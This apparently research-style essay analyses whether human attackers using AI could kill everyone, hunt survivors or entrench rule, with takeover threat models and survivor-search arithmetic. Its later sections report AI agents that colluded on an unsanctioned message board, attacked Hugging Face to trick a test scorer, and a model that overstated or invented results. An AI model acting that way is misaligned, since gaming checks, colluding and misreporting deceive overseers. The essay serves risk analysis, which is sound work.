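Whether the AI is aligned depends on whose goals it is supposed to share, a group that *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) calls the alignment target. If the target is the attacker alone, the AI is perfectly aligned. If it is everyone whose interests count morally, the AI is about as misaligned as it could be. Google DeepMind's definitions of misuse and misalignment may both apply, since the attacker and the AI each knowingly cause harm that the developer did not want. If the attacker is the developer,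 neither definition applies, because the developer wanted the harm. *Misalignment or misuse?* avoids this gap by counting an AI's designers among the people who could misuse it.

Survivors would face nearly the same threat from a delegate with this order as from a misaligned AI that wanted people dead. Redwood estimates that such misaligned AIs are rare, but a human could create an AI that acts like one on purpose. It would be worse for remote villagers than an AI that was indifferent to them and didn't need their land, because it would have a reason to go and find them.

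Whether an attack counts as human-led does affect how it might be prevented. The forum essayist thinks a solution to alignment might come too late to prevent human-led attacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung go further and argue that many alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. These techniques make AI do what its user wants more reliably, and an attacker needs that reliability to carry out a long plan through an AI. The two authors think it is possible in principle to reduce the risk of misalignment without raising the risk of misuse, for example by aligning AI with a much wider group than its owner.

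Suppose the owner repents halfway through and the AI keeps going. Under the first-match rule, this is still omnicide by an individual, because the killing began with his intent. Common usage is less settled, but it is natural to say that misuse has turned into misalignment, because the AI is now pursuing an aim its user does not intend. Martin's approach gives no clear answer, since a human decision caused the catastrophe but the AI is now working against its operator.

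Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish between static and dynamic alignment. A statically aligned AI shares its user's goals as they are now, and may keep them after he changes his mind. A dynamically aligned AI's goals change along with his. The two argue that catastrophic misuse is less likely with merely static alignment, because the AI and its user soon want different things and he can no longer use it for plans with many steps. This is persuasive for a would-be dictator, whose plans have to change as events do, but much less so for an attacker who wants everyone dead, since he needs only one goal and never has to update it.

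An owner who feels remorse can save everyone who is still alive if his AI is dynamically aligned, but not if it is statically aligned. Even a dynamically aligned AI will carry on if the order to stop cannot reach it, and by then communications may have failed. Most people would call that misuse from beginning to end, although the survivors would be no better off than with a statically aligned AI. The distinction also leaves open what a dynamically aligned AI would do if its owner died and had no current wishes for it to follow.

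In the next case, the AI turns a limited attack into a total one against its owner's wishes. It might do so while pursuing the goal its owner gave it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* gives the mild example of a self-driving car that breaks the speed limit by 30 miles an hour to get its passenger somewhere on time. An AI ordered to win a war and prevent any revenge might treat every survivor as a possible avenger.

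Critch and Tsimerman's rule would probably assign this case to the human, because his intent to kill some people started it. Transferred intent fits imperfectly, since it covers collateral damage, such as a disease that spreads beyond the people the attacker meant to infect, and here the further deaths come from new decisions by the AI. The case also fits their category for AI, which requires only that no human intended omnicide. The rule assigns it to the human only because his category comes earlier. In common usage, the original attack is misuse and the AI's widening of it is misalignment.

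This case matters most for survivors. If an AI can itself adopt the aim of killing everyone, it no longer helps that most human attackers want somebody to survive, and anyone willing to start a large enough war could set off an extinction. Alignment would also help most in this case, because an AI that did only what its owner wanted would stop where its owner wanted. If the only problem is that a weapon spreads further than planned, and the AI does nothing more, isolated communities still have a good chance of surviving.

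Finally, an AI might persuade a human to begin the attack. If he comes to want people dead, the first-match rule assigns the omnicide to him, even if the idea was entirely the AI's. If the AI tricks him into helping with something he believes is harmless, he doesn't intend to kill, so the rule assigns the omnicide to AI, provided the AI intended the deaths. People who write about AI risk would usually call both versions misalignment, because the AI is the main agent and uses the human as its instrument. Google DeepMind's researchers would probably call the first version a mixture, like their example of the malicious recruit.

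This case also shows that an adviser may have a goal of its own. Bostrom warned that an oracle might answer questions so as to "subtly manipulate us into promoting its own hidden agenda". But an AI with no agenda could also encourage an attacker. Google DeepMind's researchers cite an experiment in which a language model's opinion of an argument agreed with the user's stated view 80% of the time. A system with that tendency might tell a man with murderous ideas that his ideas were sound.

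If the AI was only flattering the attacker, its part in the attack ends when he dies or gives up. An AI with a lasting goal could look for someone else to persuade, and might outlast any single attacker. But as long as it could only give advice, it would need willing people until almost everyone was dead, and the last of them would have to kill himself.

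## Whether a human attacker with AI could keep pursuing survivors

An AI that only advises an attacker can't pursue survivors once nobody is left to act on its advice, but an AI authorised to act for the attacker could in principle continue alone. Many accounts of AI risk overlook this difference. The usual worry, as Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne summarise it in *AI Safety*, is that an AI with superhuman abilities could use them to achieve any goal, that some goals might require destroying humanity, and that the danger is much the same whether the cause is misalignment or misuse. On that view, a human attacker with AI could do whatever a hostile AI could do to survivors.

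### The inheritance argument

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The attacker wants nobody to survive.
2. AI supplies the planning and the search for survivors.
3. The attacker still has the physical means to reach them after the first strike.
4. The pursuit continues if the attacker dies or loses contact with the AI.
5. Nobody stops it.

If all five conditions hold, survivors of the first strike are no safer from a human attacker with AI than they would be from a misaligned AI trying to kill them.

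The online essay *Extinction Attacks* cites a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a biological weapon kills "almost everyone" and the survivors are "mopped up by drones". The attacker in that scenario is an AI, but a human could give the same order. Either way, people or machines would have to keep the drones charged and repaired and keep searching for survivors. Whether anyone could stop the attacker is a separate question that depends largely on what AI the defenders have.

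### Wanting nobody to survive

Very few attackers want to kill everyone, and this may be survivors' best protection. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes three kinds of belief that could plausibly lead a group to seek human extinction. Some groups want to destroy a corrupt world to make way for a better one, although many of their followers expect a chosen few to survive and rebuild. Some extreme environmentalists see humanity as a disease of the planet, although others, like the Unabomber Ted Kaczynski, would be content to end civilisation. A strong form of utilitarianism that aims to minimise suffering could imply that ending all human life would be kind, but Kallenborn and Ackerman had not seen any violent group openly adopt that view.

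Even a group that talks of killing off humanity may not mean everyone. RISE, a radical environmental group, planned to kill everyone else and then repopulate the Earth with a few of its own members. They would have had no reason to hunt one another, so the species would have survived through them. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that RISE also needed the Earth to remain habitable.

Individuals are harder to rule out. The two researchers think it almost certain that, among eight billion people, at least a handful will decide to exterminate the rest. They are reassured that one person can do much less than a group, and that the members of a group usually have to share an ideology, few of which call for killing everyone.

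The more of the work AI takes over, the weaker that reassurance becomes. An attacker whose AI only gives advice still needs accomplices for everything that happens outside a computer. An AI that carries out tasks under his direction could replace some of them. An AI delegate, which works without his direction, could replace all of them, and the attacker would then need to want the killing only long enough to order it. Kallenborn and Ackerman concluded in 2023 that the likelihood of terrorism causing existential harm was "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term", partly because the ambitions of such groups had far exceeded their abilities. A capable delegate would do more to close that gap than the other forms of AI.

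An aim of killing everyone includes the attackers. A group with this aim has to get its own members to die at the end, including any who have stopped believing in it. If the AI is only an adviser or a directed operator, this depends on the group's own resolve. An AI acting as a delegate might carry out the killing even if the members changed their minds.

### Finding the last groups

AI could help with planning in any of the three roles. Searching is much more demanding, because even a very good search leaves a great many people alive.

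A first strike with a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 survivors. If they lived in 8,000 groups of 100, a pursuer who found and killed nine groups in ten would still leave 800 groups, or 80,000 people. To get below 5,000, the 2022 forecasting tournament's threshold for extinction, the pursuer would have to find and kill over 99.3% of the groups, leaving fewer than 50. Rodriguez's analysis suggests that as few as 300 survivors could restore the population, according to a summary of the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). To leave fewer than 300, the pursuer could miss at most two groups.

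The attacker could search more than once. If every pass found nine in ten of the groups still alive, 80,000 people would remain after the first pass, 8,000 after the second and 800 after the third. But the groups that escape the first pass are likely to be the hardest to find. If 1% of the groups, or 80, live where his methods don't work at all, their 8,000 people will still be alive however many times he repeats the search. To reach them, he would have to work out why he is failing and try something else.

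An AI adviser could suggest something else to try, but people would have to do it. An AI operator directed by a person could search many places at once, but the search would be limited by how well that person could follow its reports. An AI delegate could both search and learn as it went, so delegate is the only role in which AI does the whole search.

Rehearsal would help an attacker less in pursuing survivors than in the first strike. When the small groups in Critch and Tsimerman's story carry out the attack they simulated, "most or all humans" die, which leaves open whether anyone survives. A simulation might predict fairly well how power stations or governments fail, but it would be a poor guide to what thousands of frightened families do afterwards. Information about where they lived would be out of date as soon as they fled.

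The example slightly favours the survivors in one respect. A group of 100 is at the bottom of Rodriguez's range for a population that can last, so most groups would eventually have to find partners in other groups. Travelling would expose them to a pursuer, and some groups might die out because they stayed hidden out of fear, even if nobody was pursuing them.

### What the attack destroys

A search on this scale takes machines or people, and both need supplies. RAND's researchers expected the infrastructure behind today's AI to shut down once enough people had died. According to AI Impacts, a research group, it would be very hard to replace. AI chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with only a few key companies at each step. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in engineers' heads.

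In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 interview, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss how many people it takes to sustain today's AI systems. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, guesses tens of millions.

This dependence gives a misaligned AI a reason to wait. An AI with long-term goals needs to survive to achieve them, so killing its suppliers too early would defeat its purpose. AI Impacts calls killing them anyway a form of murder-suicide and notes that humans sometimes commit it. A man who wants everyone dead, himself included, would not mind losing the power grid as long as everyone died. So dependence on society is less likely to deter a human attacker, but it would limit what he could do once society was gone.

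Suppose thirty people who aim to kill everyone shut themselves in a compound before the first strike. They have food for decades, solar panels, a workshop, a fleet of drones and 4,000 AI chips. Outside, society has collapsed and the 8,000 groups of survivors remain. Nobody attacks the compound, and the AI works as well as its owners could want. How long could they keep pursuing the survivors?

Moving parts are more of a problem than chips and might fail first. If each chip lasts six years in use and the spares keep perfectly in storage, the group can run 1,000 at a time for 24 years, or 250 at a time for 96 years, though with less computing power the AI could direct fewer searches. Lee's main doubt about robots concerns repair, since a machine whose elbow motor wears out in a week is no use without a factory to send it back to. If a tenth of the drones broke beyond repair every year, the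 group would have 35% of its fleet after ten years, 12% after twenty and 1.5% after forty, so it would have the fewest drones when the only survivors left to find were the best hidden.

The thirty people are outnumbered by about 27,000 to one. They will fall ill and grow old, and any of them may repent. But they have hands, which an AI acting alone would lack. Lee regards the human hand as miraculous, sensitive and precise in ways that present robots are not, and a cut finger heals by itself. An AI adviser could teach thirty willing people to repair many things, but a failed repair would ruin the part, and nobody is making replacements.

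The group could also loot the many chips, batteries and vehicles left unused after nearly everyone had died, so the figures above are probably too low for a group willing to go out and collect them. Going out would be dangerous, though, and survivors would want some of the same goods. The supplies would also decay over time.

How the attack ends depends on the AI's role. If it is an adviser, the thirty have to travel and kill in person, and it is hard to imagine them killing more than a small part of the 8,000 groups. If it is a directed operator, the drones carry out the attack until the last of the thirty dies, then finish their remaining orders and stop. If it is a delegate, the drones continue until the parts run out. In this compound, delegating the attack could add years to the pursuit, perhaps decades, but not centuries.

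### When the attacker dies

Whether decades are enough depends on how quickly the survivors recover. Suppose 5,000 people are still alive and their number grows by 1% a year. There would be about 7,400 of them after 40 years and about 5 million after 700 years.

An attacker in his thirties could pursue survivors for perhaps 40 years. Their population growth hardly matters over that time, so his success depends on how many of them he finds. If any groups outlive him, they are free to grow, and a few centuries later there are millions of people again.

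A pursuer that never wears out can succeed with a much lower kill rate. Suppose it kills only 2% of the survivors each year, so that their number falls by about 1% a year overall. After 40 years about 3,300 of the 5,000 remain, so a human attacker with the same kill rate would have failed if the pursuit ended then. After 700 years about four remain. The steady 2% is an assumption that favours the pursuer, since people hunted for generations would presumably get better at hiding.

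Weapons that outlast the attacker would not necessarily pursue survivors. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of omnicide by states, automated drone fleets go on fighting as the people who sent them die out, but they respond to border violations. A family in a forest might be safe from them if it never came near a border. To pursue the family, the drones would need an order that covered it and the ability to work out where it had gone.

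Over 700 years, a pursuer would wear out more than a hundred generations of chips. No stockpile could supply that many, so a pursuit lasting centuries would need working mines, chip factories and power plants. Ajeya Cotra's 2026 essay on self-sufficient AI describes something similar, AI systems that, with their robots and industry, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. A pursuer's system would not have to grow as Cotra's would, but it would have to maintain and replace everything it used and cope with any shortages or accidents.

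Cotra thinks such a system might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee's median is 50 years, with a chance below 10% that it happens within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never does. Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are held back mostly by the AI that controls them, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks their hands, reliability and running costs are also far behind, and that going from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of robots would still take 10 to 20 years.

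They also disagree about know-how. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on such work because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could do a new task badly at first and then learn from its mistakes. Present evidence can't settle the question, but Lee's view seems more likely to hold for an attack in the next few years, and Cotra's is a serious possibility after that.

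A human-led attack might need less automation than an AI acting alone, because it starts with willing people. Cotra says that once AI needs only thousands of humans to sustain it, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors becomes very important. A large cult might supply that many. Lee doubts that the number would ever be so small while robots still needed any help, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. For example, a mine in Chile that needed only one person would still need that person on site. The followers would also grow old, so to keep the machines running for centuries they would have to raise children and train them to do the work. The attackers would then be a surviving population themselves.

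The next table brings together what AI could contribute in each role.

| Property | Adviser | Directed operator | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A total aim | The attacker and his accomplices must all keep it | The attacker must keep it, with fewer accomplices | One person must hold it once, and the AI keeps it afterwards |
| Planning and search | AI helps to plan, and people do the searching | AI searches as far as the attacker can direct it | AI searches and changes its methods by itself |
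| Physical means after the first strike | Whatever the attackers can use and mend by hand | Machines, until the spare parts run out | The same, unless the machines can make their own replacements |
| Continuing without the attacker | No | Only to the end of the current order | Yes, for as long as power and machines last |

### Ruling survivors instead of killing them

An attacker could also cause an existential catastrophe while leaving most people alive. A group could use AI to take over a powerful state and then the rest of the world. If nobody could ever remove it, billions of people would survive but never regain any say over the future.

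Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent human disempowerment as an endpoint distinct from extinction and irreversible collapse, in which humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it. This can happen without a disaster, and even if people live on in comfort. They mainly have in mind societies that gradually hand over their decisions to AI. The definition fits rule by a clique less well, because a few humans would keep their influence, though the result would be much the same for everyone else.

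This route requires far less of the attacker than extermination does. Many more people also want power than want everyone dead. A ruler does not need to find every hidden family, since a family in a forest cannot overthrow him. He also keeps the power stations, factories and workers that the people in the sealed compound had to do without.

It might also become possible sooner. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces follow its instructions exactly. He thinks this would be theoretically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra also finds it plausible that AI systems could keep firm control of the world while still depending on humans for important physical work. Both describe rule by AI, but people whom the AI obeyed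 could presumably rule the same way.

Rulers who need workers and soldiers are vulnerable to those people refusing to cooperate, which has brought down many governments. AI that could do the fighting, surveillance and management would make rulers less dependent on anyone's loyalty, but it would not necessarily make their rule permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against inferring a permanent loss because people have not recovered by some arbitrary date, and ask for an account of why every realistic path to recovery would stay closed. The fact that a regime had lasted a century would be far from enough to show that.

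The hardest part of such an account is succession. The founders will die, and their heirs may quarrel or turn out to be kinder. The founders could instead leave an AI delegate with orders to preserve the regime. If the heirs can change those orders, the regime may one day reform itself. If they can't, the AI is in charge once the founders die, which is hard to distinguish from an AI takeover except that humans chose its aims.

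After a collapse, a human attacker could also block recovery as an AI in control might, by attacking only the villages that began to rebuild industry. That would make the search much easier, since a power station is harder to hide than a family, and most of the 8,000 groups would need no attention for generations. But he could never stop. Growing at 1% a year, 5,000 people would take about 510 years to reach 800,000, and they would be as able to build a factory then as at the start. Suppressing the survivors would be easier at any given moment than exterminating them, but extermination would eventually end, while suppression would require machines that maintain themselves or a long line of successors who all still wanted to live without much industry of their own.

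### How much a human attacker inherits

The inheritance argument is most convincing when the attacker delegates to an AI whose machines can maintain and replace themselves. After giving the order, the attacker could die, repent or lose contact, and survivors would still face the same adaptive pursuer, which has no lifespan. Kallenborn and Ackerman acknowledge that a superintelligence "controlled or inspired by terrorists" could conceivably exterminate humanity.

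Such a delegate might attack earlier than a misaligned AI would. An AI that cared about its own future would have a reason to wait until it could live without people, but a delegate might not care about its future if its owner didn't. An attack made too early would be less likely to cause extinction, because the machines would run down as they did in the compound.

The delegate's owner might also be patient. Critch and Tsimerman include among the motives of omnicidal individuals the wish for a "fresh start" in which AI replaces humans and their flaws. Someone with that motive would want a machine civilisation that lasts, so he would have good reason to make sure the machines could look after themselves before he ordered the attack.

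Robots may not be the only way to keep pursuing survivors. Cotra thinks it plausible that a superintelligence would skip the robot economy and develop small, self-replicating machines modelled partly on living things. Most of the limits on the sealed compound would disappear, because the pursuer would no longer need chip factories or spare motors. Lee accepts that enough clever AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades.

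The best argument against inheritance is that people who want everyone dead are unlikely to control such machines. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online post, suggests that the robot industry behind such an attack would have to grow to a size comparable to the whole world economy, and that hiding it could be difficult. AI Impacts similarly thinks it would be much easier to notice an AI practising chip manufacture or running its own power grid than to notice it lying about its aims. A cult could not build all this in secret. A government or a very large company might build it openly, but such organisations have citizens, staff and customers, and little reason to want no survivors.

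In Critch and Tsimerman's story of omnicide by institutions, a robotics company comes closer than any of the other human attackers they describe to having the means to pursue survivors indefinitely, because its robots mine and manufacture enough to produce more robots. But the company releases its pathogens to end a war, so it has no motive to pursue the survivors, who presumably include its own vaccinated staff.

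However, an attacker might not need to build its own industrial base. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, because that will be faster and cheaper. If they do, the machines that a delegate would need will already exist, and an attacker would have to gain and keep control of enough of them. That would still be very hard for a small group, but a capable AI might help.

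Lee, by contrast, expects that for a long time companies will find it cheapest to let specialised machines do 95 to 99% of a job and pay a person to do the rest. If so, even the most advanced factories an attacker could seize would stop when their workers died. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole chain of AI production and track how many people it needs, and how many could die without affecting the AI. She wants the figures to judge the risk of an AI takeover, but they would be just as useful for assessing human attackers. As long as production needs millions of people, an attack that kills nearly everyone also limits how long the attacker's own machines can keep running.

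## What tests and incidents show about AI's help to attackers

Most published evidence on AI-assisted attacks concerns the first strike, such as tests of whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work a biological attack would need. The fate of survivors depends more on whether AI can keep working towards a goal for a long time with little or no direction. The evidence on that is indirect and comes from tests of how long a task AI can finish, simulated break-ins to computer networks, and two real incidents in which AI agents did most of the work of an attack.

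### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices in a physical laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together stood in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

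The main measure was how many people finished all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group without AI did slightly better, but a difference that small could easily arise by chance.

However, the AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. When the researchers split the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people start and get further, but it didn't help more of them finish within eight weeks.

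After the trial, the team pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes both a small harm and a large benefit. Using the same model, the team estimated a gain of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together, so there is no sign that the gain multiplies from task to task, which would give nearly 2.9 over three tasks.

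The participants' experience suggests why the gain was small. The models often proposed the wrong materials, and beginners were unlikely to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used the AI more did no better at growing cells. Between weeks two and eight, AI users became less confident that the AI was helping them, while the internet group became more confident that it would have helped.

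The trial was too small to settle the question. Its designers expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Specialists and superforecasters the team surveyed expected 12% and 27% respectively, so they overestimated both the beginners' ability and the AI's help. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing. It is fairly good evidence against an enormous benefit from AI but does little to rule out a moderate one.

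Some of the trial's other limits make a real attack look easier than it would be. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to join the tasks into one continuous project. Other limits make an attack look harder. People with scientific training can judge an AI's answers and might gain more than the beginners did, and the models were from mid-2025. *AI #196*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, reports that by late November 2026 OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, which are more than a year newer than any model in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

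Whatever the true figure is, it applies only to the first strike, because easier laboratory work does not help an attacker reach a community that has cut itself off.

### The length of task AI can finish

The best-known measure of how much AI can do by itself is the "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task an AI agent would complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR pays professionals to do most of its software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to an AI's success rate against human time, and the horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

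A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the AI can manage, not how long it can act alone. AI agents typically finish a task several times faster than a person would. An agent could run for weeks on an easy task or go wrong within minutes on a hard one.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart, with a notice that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long as 16 hours, or almost exactly seven doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, seven doublings would take 28 months, and an AI that could finish half of all year-long software tasks would arrive around September 2028.

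*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post by ErnestScribbler (2026), allows for uncertainty in the human task times that METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

Progress might also speed up. In November 2026, METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. The magazine also quotes Cotra, who says some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". If that is right, forecasts that assume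 steady progress greatly underestimate how fast AI will improve. She agrees that the debate badly needs more concrete evidence.

Work inside AI companies suggests a longer wait. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark trend with figures that Google and OpenAI have released about their own use of AI. Adjusted for unclear or impossible requests, the figures show AI succeeding 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who don't know the project, and they may need up to ten times as long as an expert who does. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

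| Assumption | Doublings needed to reach 2,000 hours | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A 16-hour horizon that doubles every four months | 7 | 28 months |
| The true starting horizon is 2.3 times shorter (7 hours) | 8.2 | 33 months |
| The true starting horizon is 2.3 times longer (37 hours) | 5.8 | 23 months |
| The horizon doubles every two months | 7 | 14 months |
| Horizons on real work are 33 times shorter than on the benchmark | 12 | 48 months |

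The last row assumes that the gap Naam found at 80% success also holds at 50% and stays the same size over time. If the gap is widening, as he argues, 48 months is too short.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Any doubling time estimated partly from progress on tasks under 30 minutes may be too short for the years ahead.

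METR has since extended its test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America, along with some where success is a matter of judgement. Progress on checkable tasks was still exponential, but the models did much worse on the judgement tasks. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its researchers considered none of the designs useful.

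### Why the trend does not carry over to a collapsed world

Even if the trend holds until an attacker has an AI with a time horizon of one working year, it would stop when society collapsed. Horizons lengthen because companies keep training better models, which takes engineers, data centres and money. After the collapse, the attacker would have the AI he started with, plus whatever it could learn as it worked.

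Finding every survivor also differs from METR's older tasks, which are self-contained, with clear instructions and results a computer can score. Nobody can score an attempt to leave no survivors that way, because an empty valley looks the same from a distance as one where a family is well hidden. AI has improved fastest on tasks where a machine can check the answer, since developers can then automatically reward correct answers. It has improved more slowly where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and both are true of the last part of a search for survivors.

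However, much of a pursuit would not require a long time horizon. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or many copies of an AI could divide them. A search of 8,000 known places could be divided in the same way. If checking each place takes a person less than a day, an AI with a 16-hour time horizon could already do the planning, provided it had machines to send.

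The work becomes a year-long kind of task once the attacker has to find the groups that escaped the first search. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair uncovers a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. Searching for these groups is similar, and the people can move. In the earlier example, where one group in a hundred lived beyond the reach of the attacker's methods, nearly all the difficulty lay in those last 80 groups. A time horizon measured on software gives very little idea of how an AI would do against them.

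### Breaking into networks

Tasks with many steps test more directly whether AI can carry out a plan, since a mistake at any point can ruin the rest. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has simulated a 32-step attack on a company's computer network. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the improvement on such simulations significant.

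A newer version of the same model later finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten. AISI points out that important jumps in ability can happen without a new model release.

If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of one another, three successes in ten would mean getting each step right about 96% of the time, and six in ten would mean about 98%. Even at the higher rate, an AI would complete a 1,000-step plan less than once in a million attempts. To succeed half the time, it would need 99.93% reliability at every step. Real plans leave more room for error, because an AI that notices a mistake can often go back and correct it.

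AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, so they were easier to break into than a well-run company's. A collapsed world would also have few network defenders, but it would have few networks worth attacking, and a village without electricity would have none. Hacking skill would matter earlier, when an attacker might use it to seize the data centres, factories or robots he would need to pursue survivors.

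In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it attributed to the Chinese state, using its Claude models to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that the group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. AI carried out 80 to 90% of the detailed work, while people chose the targets, approved important steps such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it, and decided which data to steal.

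In the terms used here, Claude was a directed operator, so the campaign gives some idea of how many operations one person can direct. If people did 10 to 20% of the work, measured in hours, each could have kept between four and nine operations going. Anthropic's two worked examples suggest more. In one, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing one to four hours of the AI's work. At the midpoints of those ranges, one reviewer could keep up with 25 such operations. The earlier illustration of an attacker directing ten operations at once falls between these figures.

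The people still had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A spy can discover that a password is false by trying it, but an attacker hunting for survivors would have much more trouble catching a false report that nobody was left on an island, and one such report could be enough to let humanity survive.

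The campaign also depended on its victims' society continuing to function, because the AI ran on a company's servers. Anthropic banned the accounts it identified over the following ten days, and the group could not have prevented this. An attacker who planned to continue attacking after a collapse would need a copy of the AI on his own machines. Unless he could steal a better model, he would have to use an openly released one, and these tend to lag behind the best.

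Incidents like this are no longer rare. An index of Anthropic's reports lists several dozen tracked groups under the September 2026 misuse report, though that count gives little indication of how many of them would want to kill anyone.

### Agents that nobody was directing

In July 2026, a large number of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while taking a test of hacking skills. No one had told them to attack it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what researchers from METR and Redwood Research found when they studied the agents' records.

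One agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately, and on 8 July it set up a message board that the agents were not supposed to have. More than 50 others posted there within a few hours. Over the week under study, about 1,200 agents used the board to help one another cheat, although each ran in a separate environment. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 of them joined, most often to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer.

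No person intended the attack, so it was a case of misalignment rather than misuse. But it bears on what AI agents working for an attacker might be able to do, because these agents pursued a difficult project for days without human direction and kept it going when individual agents dropped out. The agent that started the board passed its work to another with the same task and a larger budget, and some agents ended their own runs so that the others could learn from what happened.

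That last detail bears on Kallenborn and Ackerman's point that a group trying to kill everyone has to share an ideology. The 700 agents didn't need one, and some of them gave up their own runs for a fairly trivial purpose. Ending a run is hardly comparable to dying, since the same model keeps working in other copies, but for a human attacker that is the advantage of using copies instead of followers.

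The agents' persistence had limits that matter for the survivor argument. They had one narrow aim, and they could often test quickly whether an idea worked. OpenAI supplied computers and electricity. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that the investigators call "highly persistent", while GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for only about 5%. So persistence may vary greatly between models, and an outsider might not be able to get a highly persistent one.

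The investigation's data came almost entirely from 7 to 13 July, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded questions such as how well the safeguards had worked. OpenAI has said elsewhere that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. If so, the researchers studied only part of a longer episode.

### Keeping the machines running

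All of these agents used computers that somebody else maintained. Once society had collapsed, an attacker's machines would have to keep running without outside help, and none of the tests above required an agent to repair anything physical.

The closest measurements are of software work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November edition of the company's report on its own use of AI, found that agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, but only 35% at launching the training and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. On this evidence, AI is better at monitoring a working system than at building or changing one. The machines in the sealed compound would need plenty of monitoring, but as parts failed they would increasingly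 need unplanned changes.

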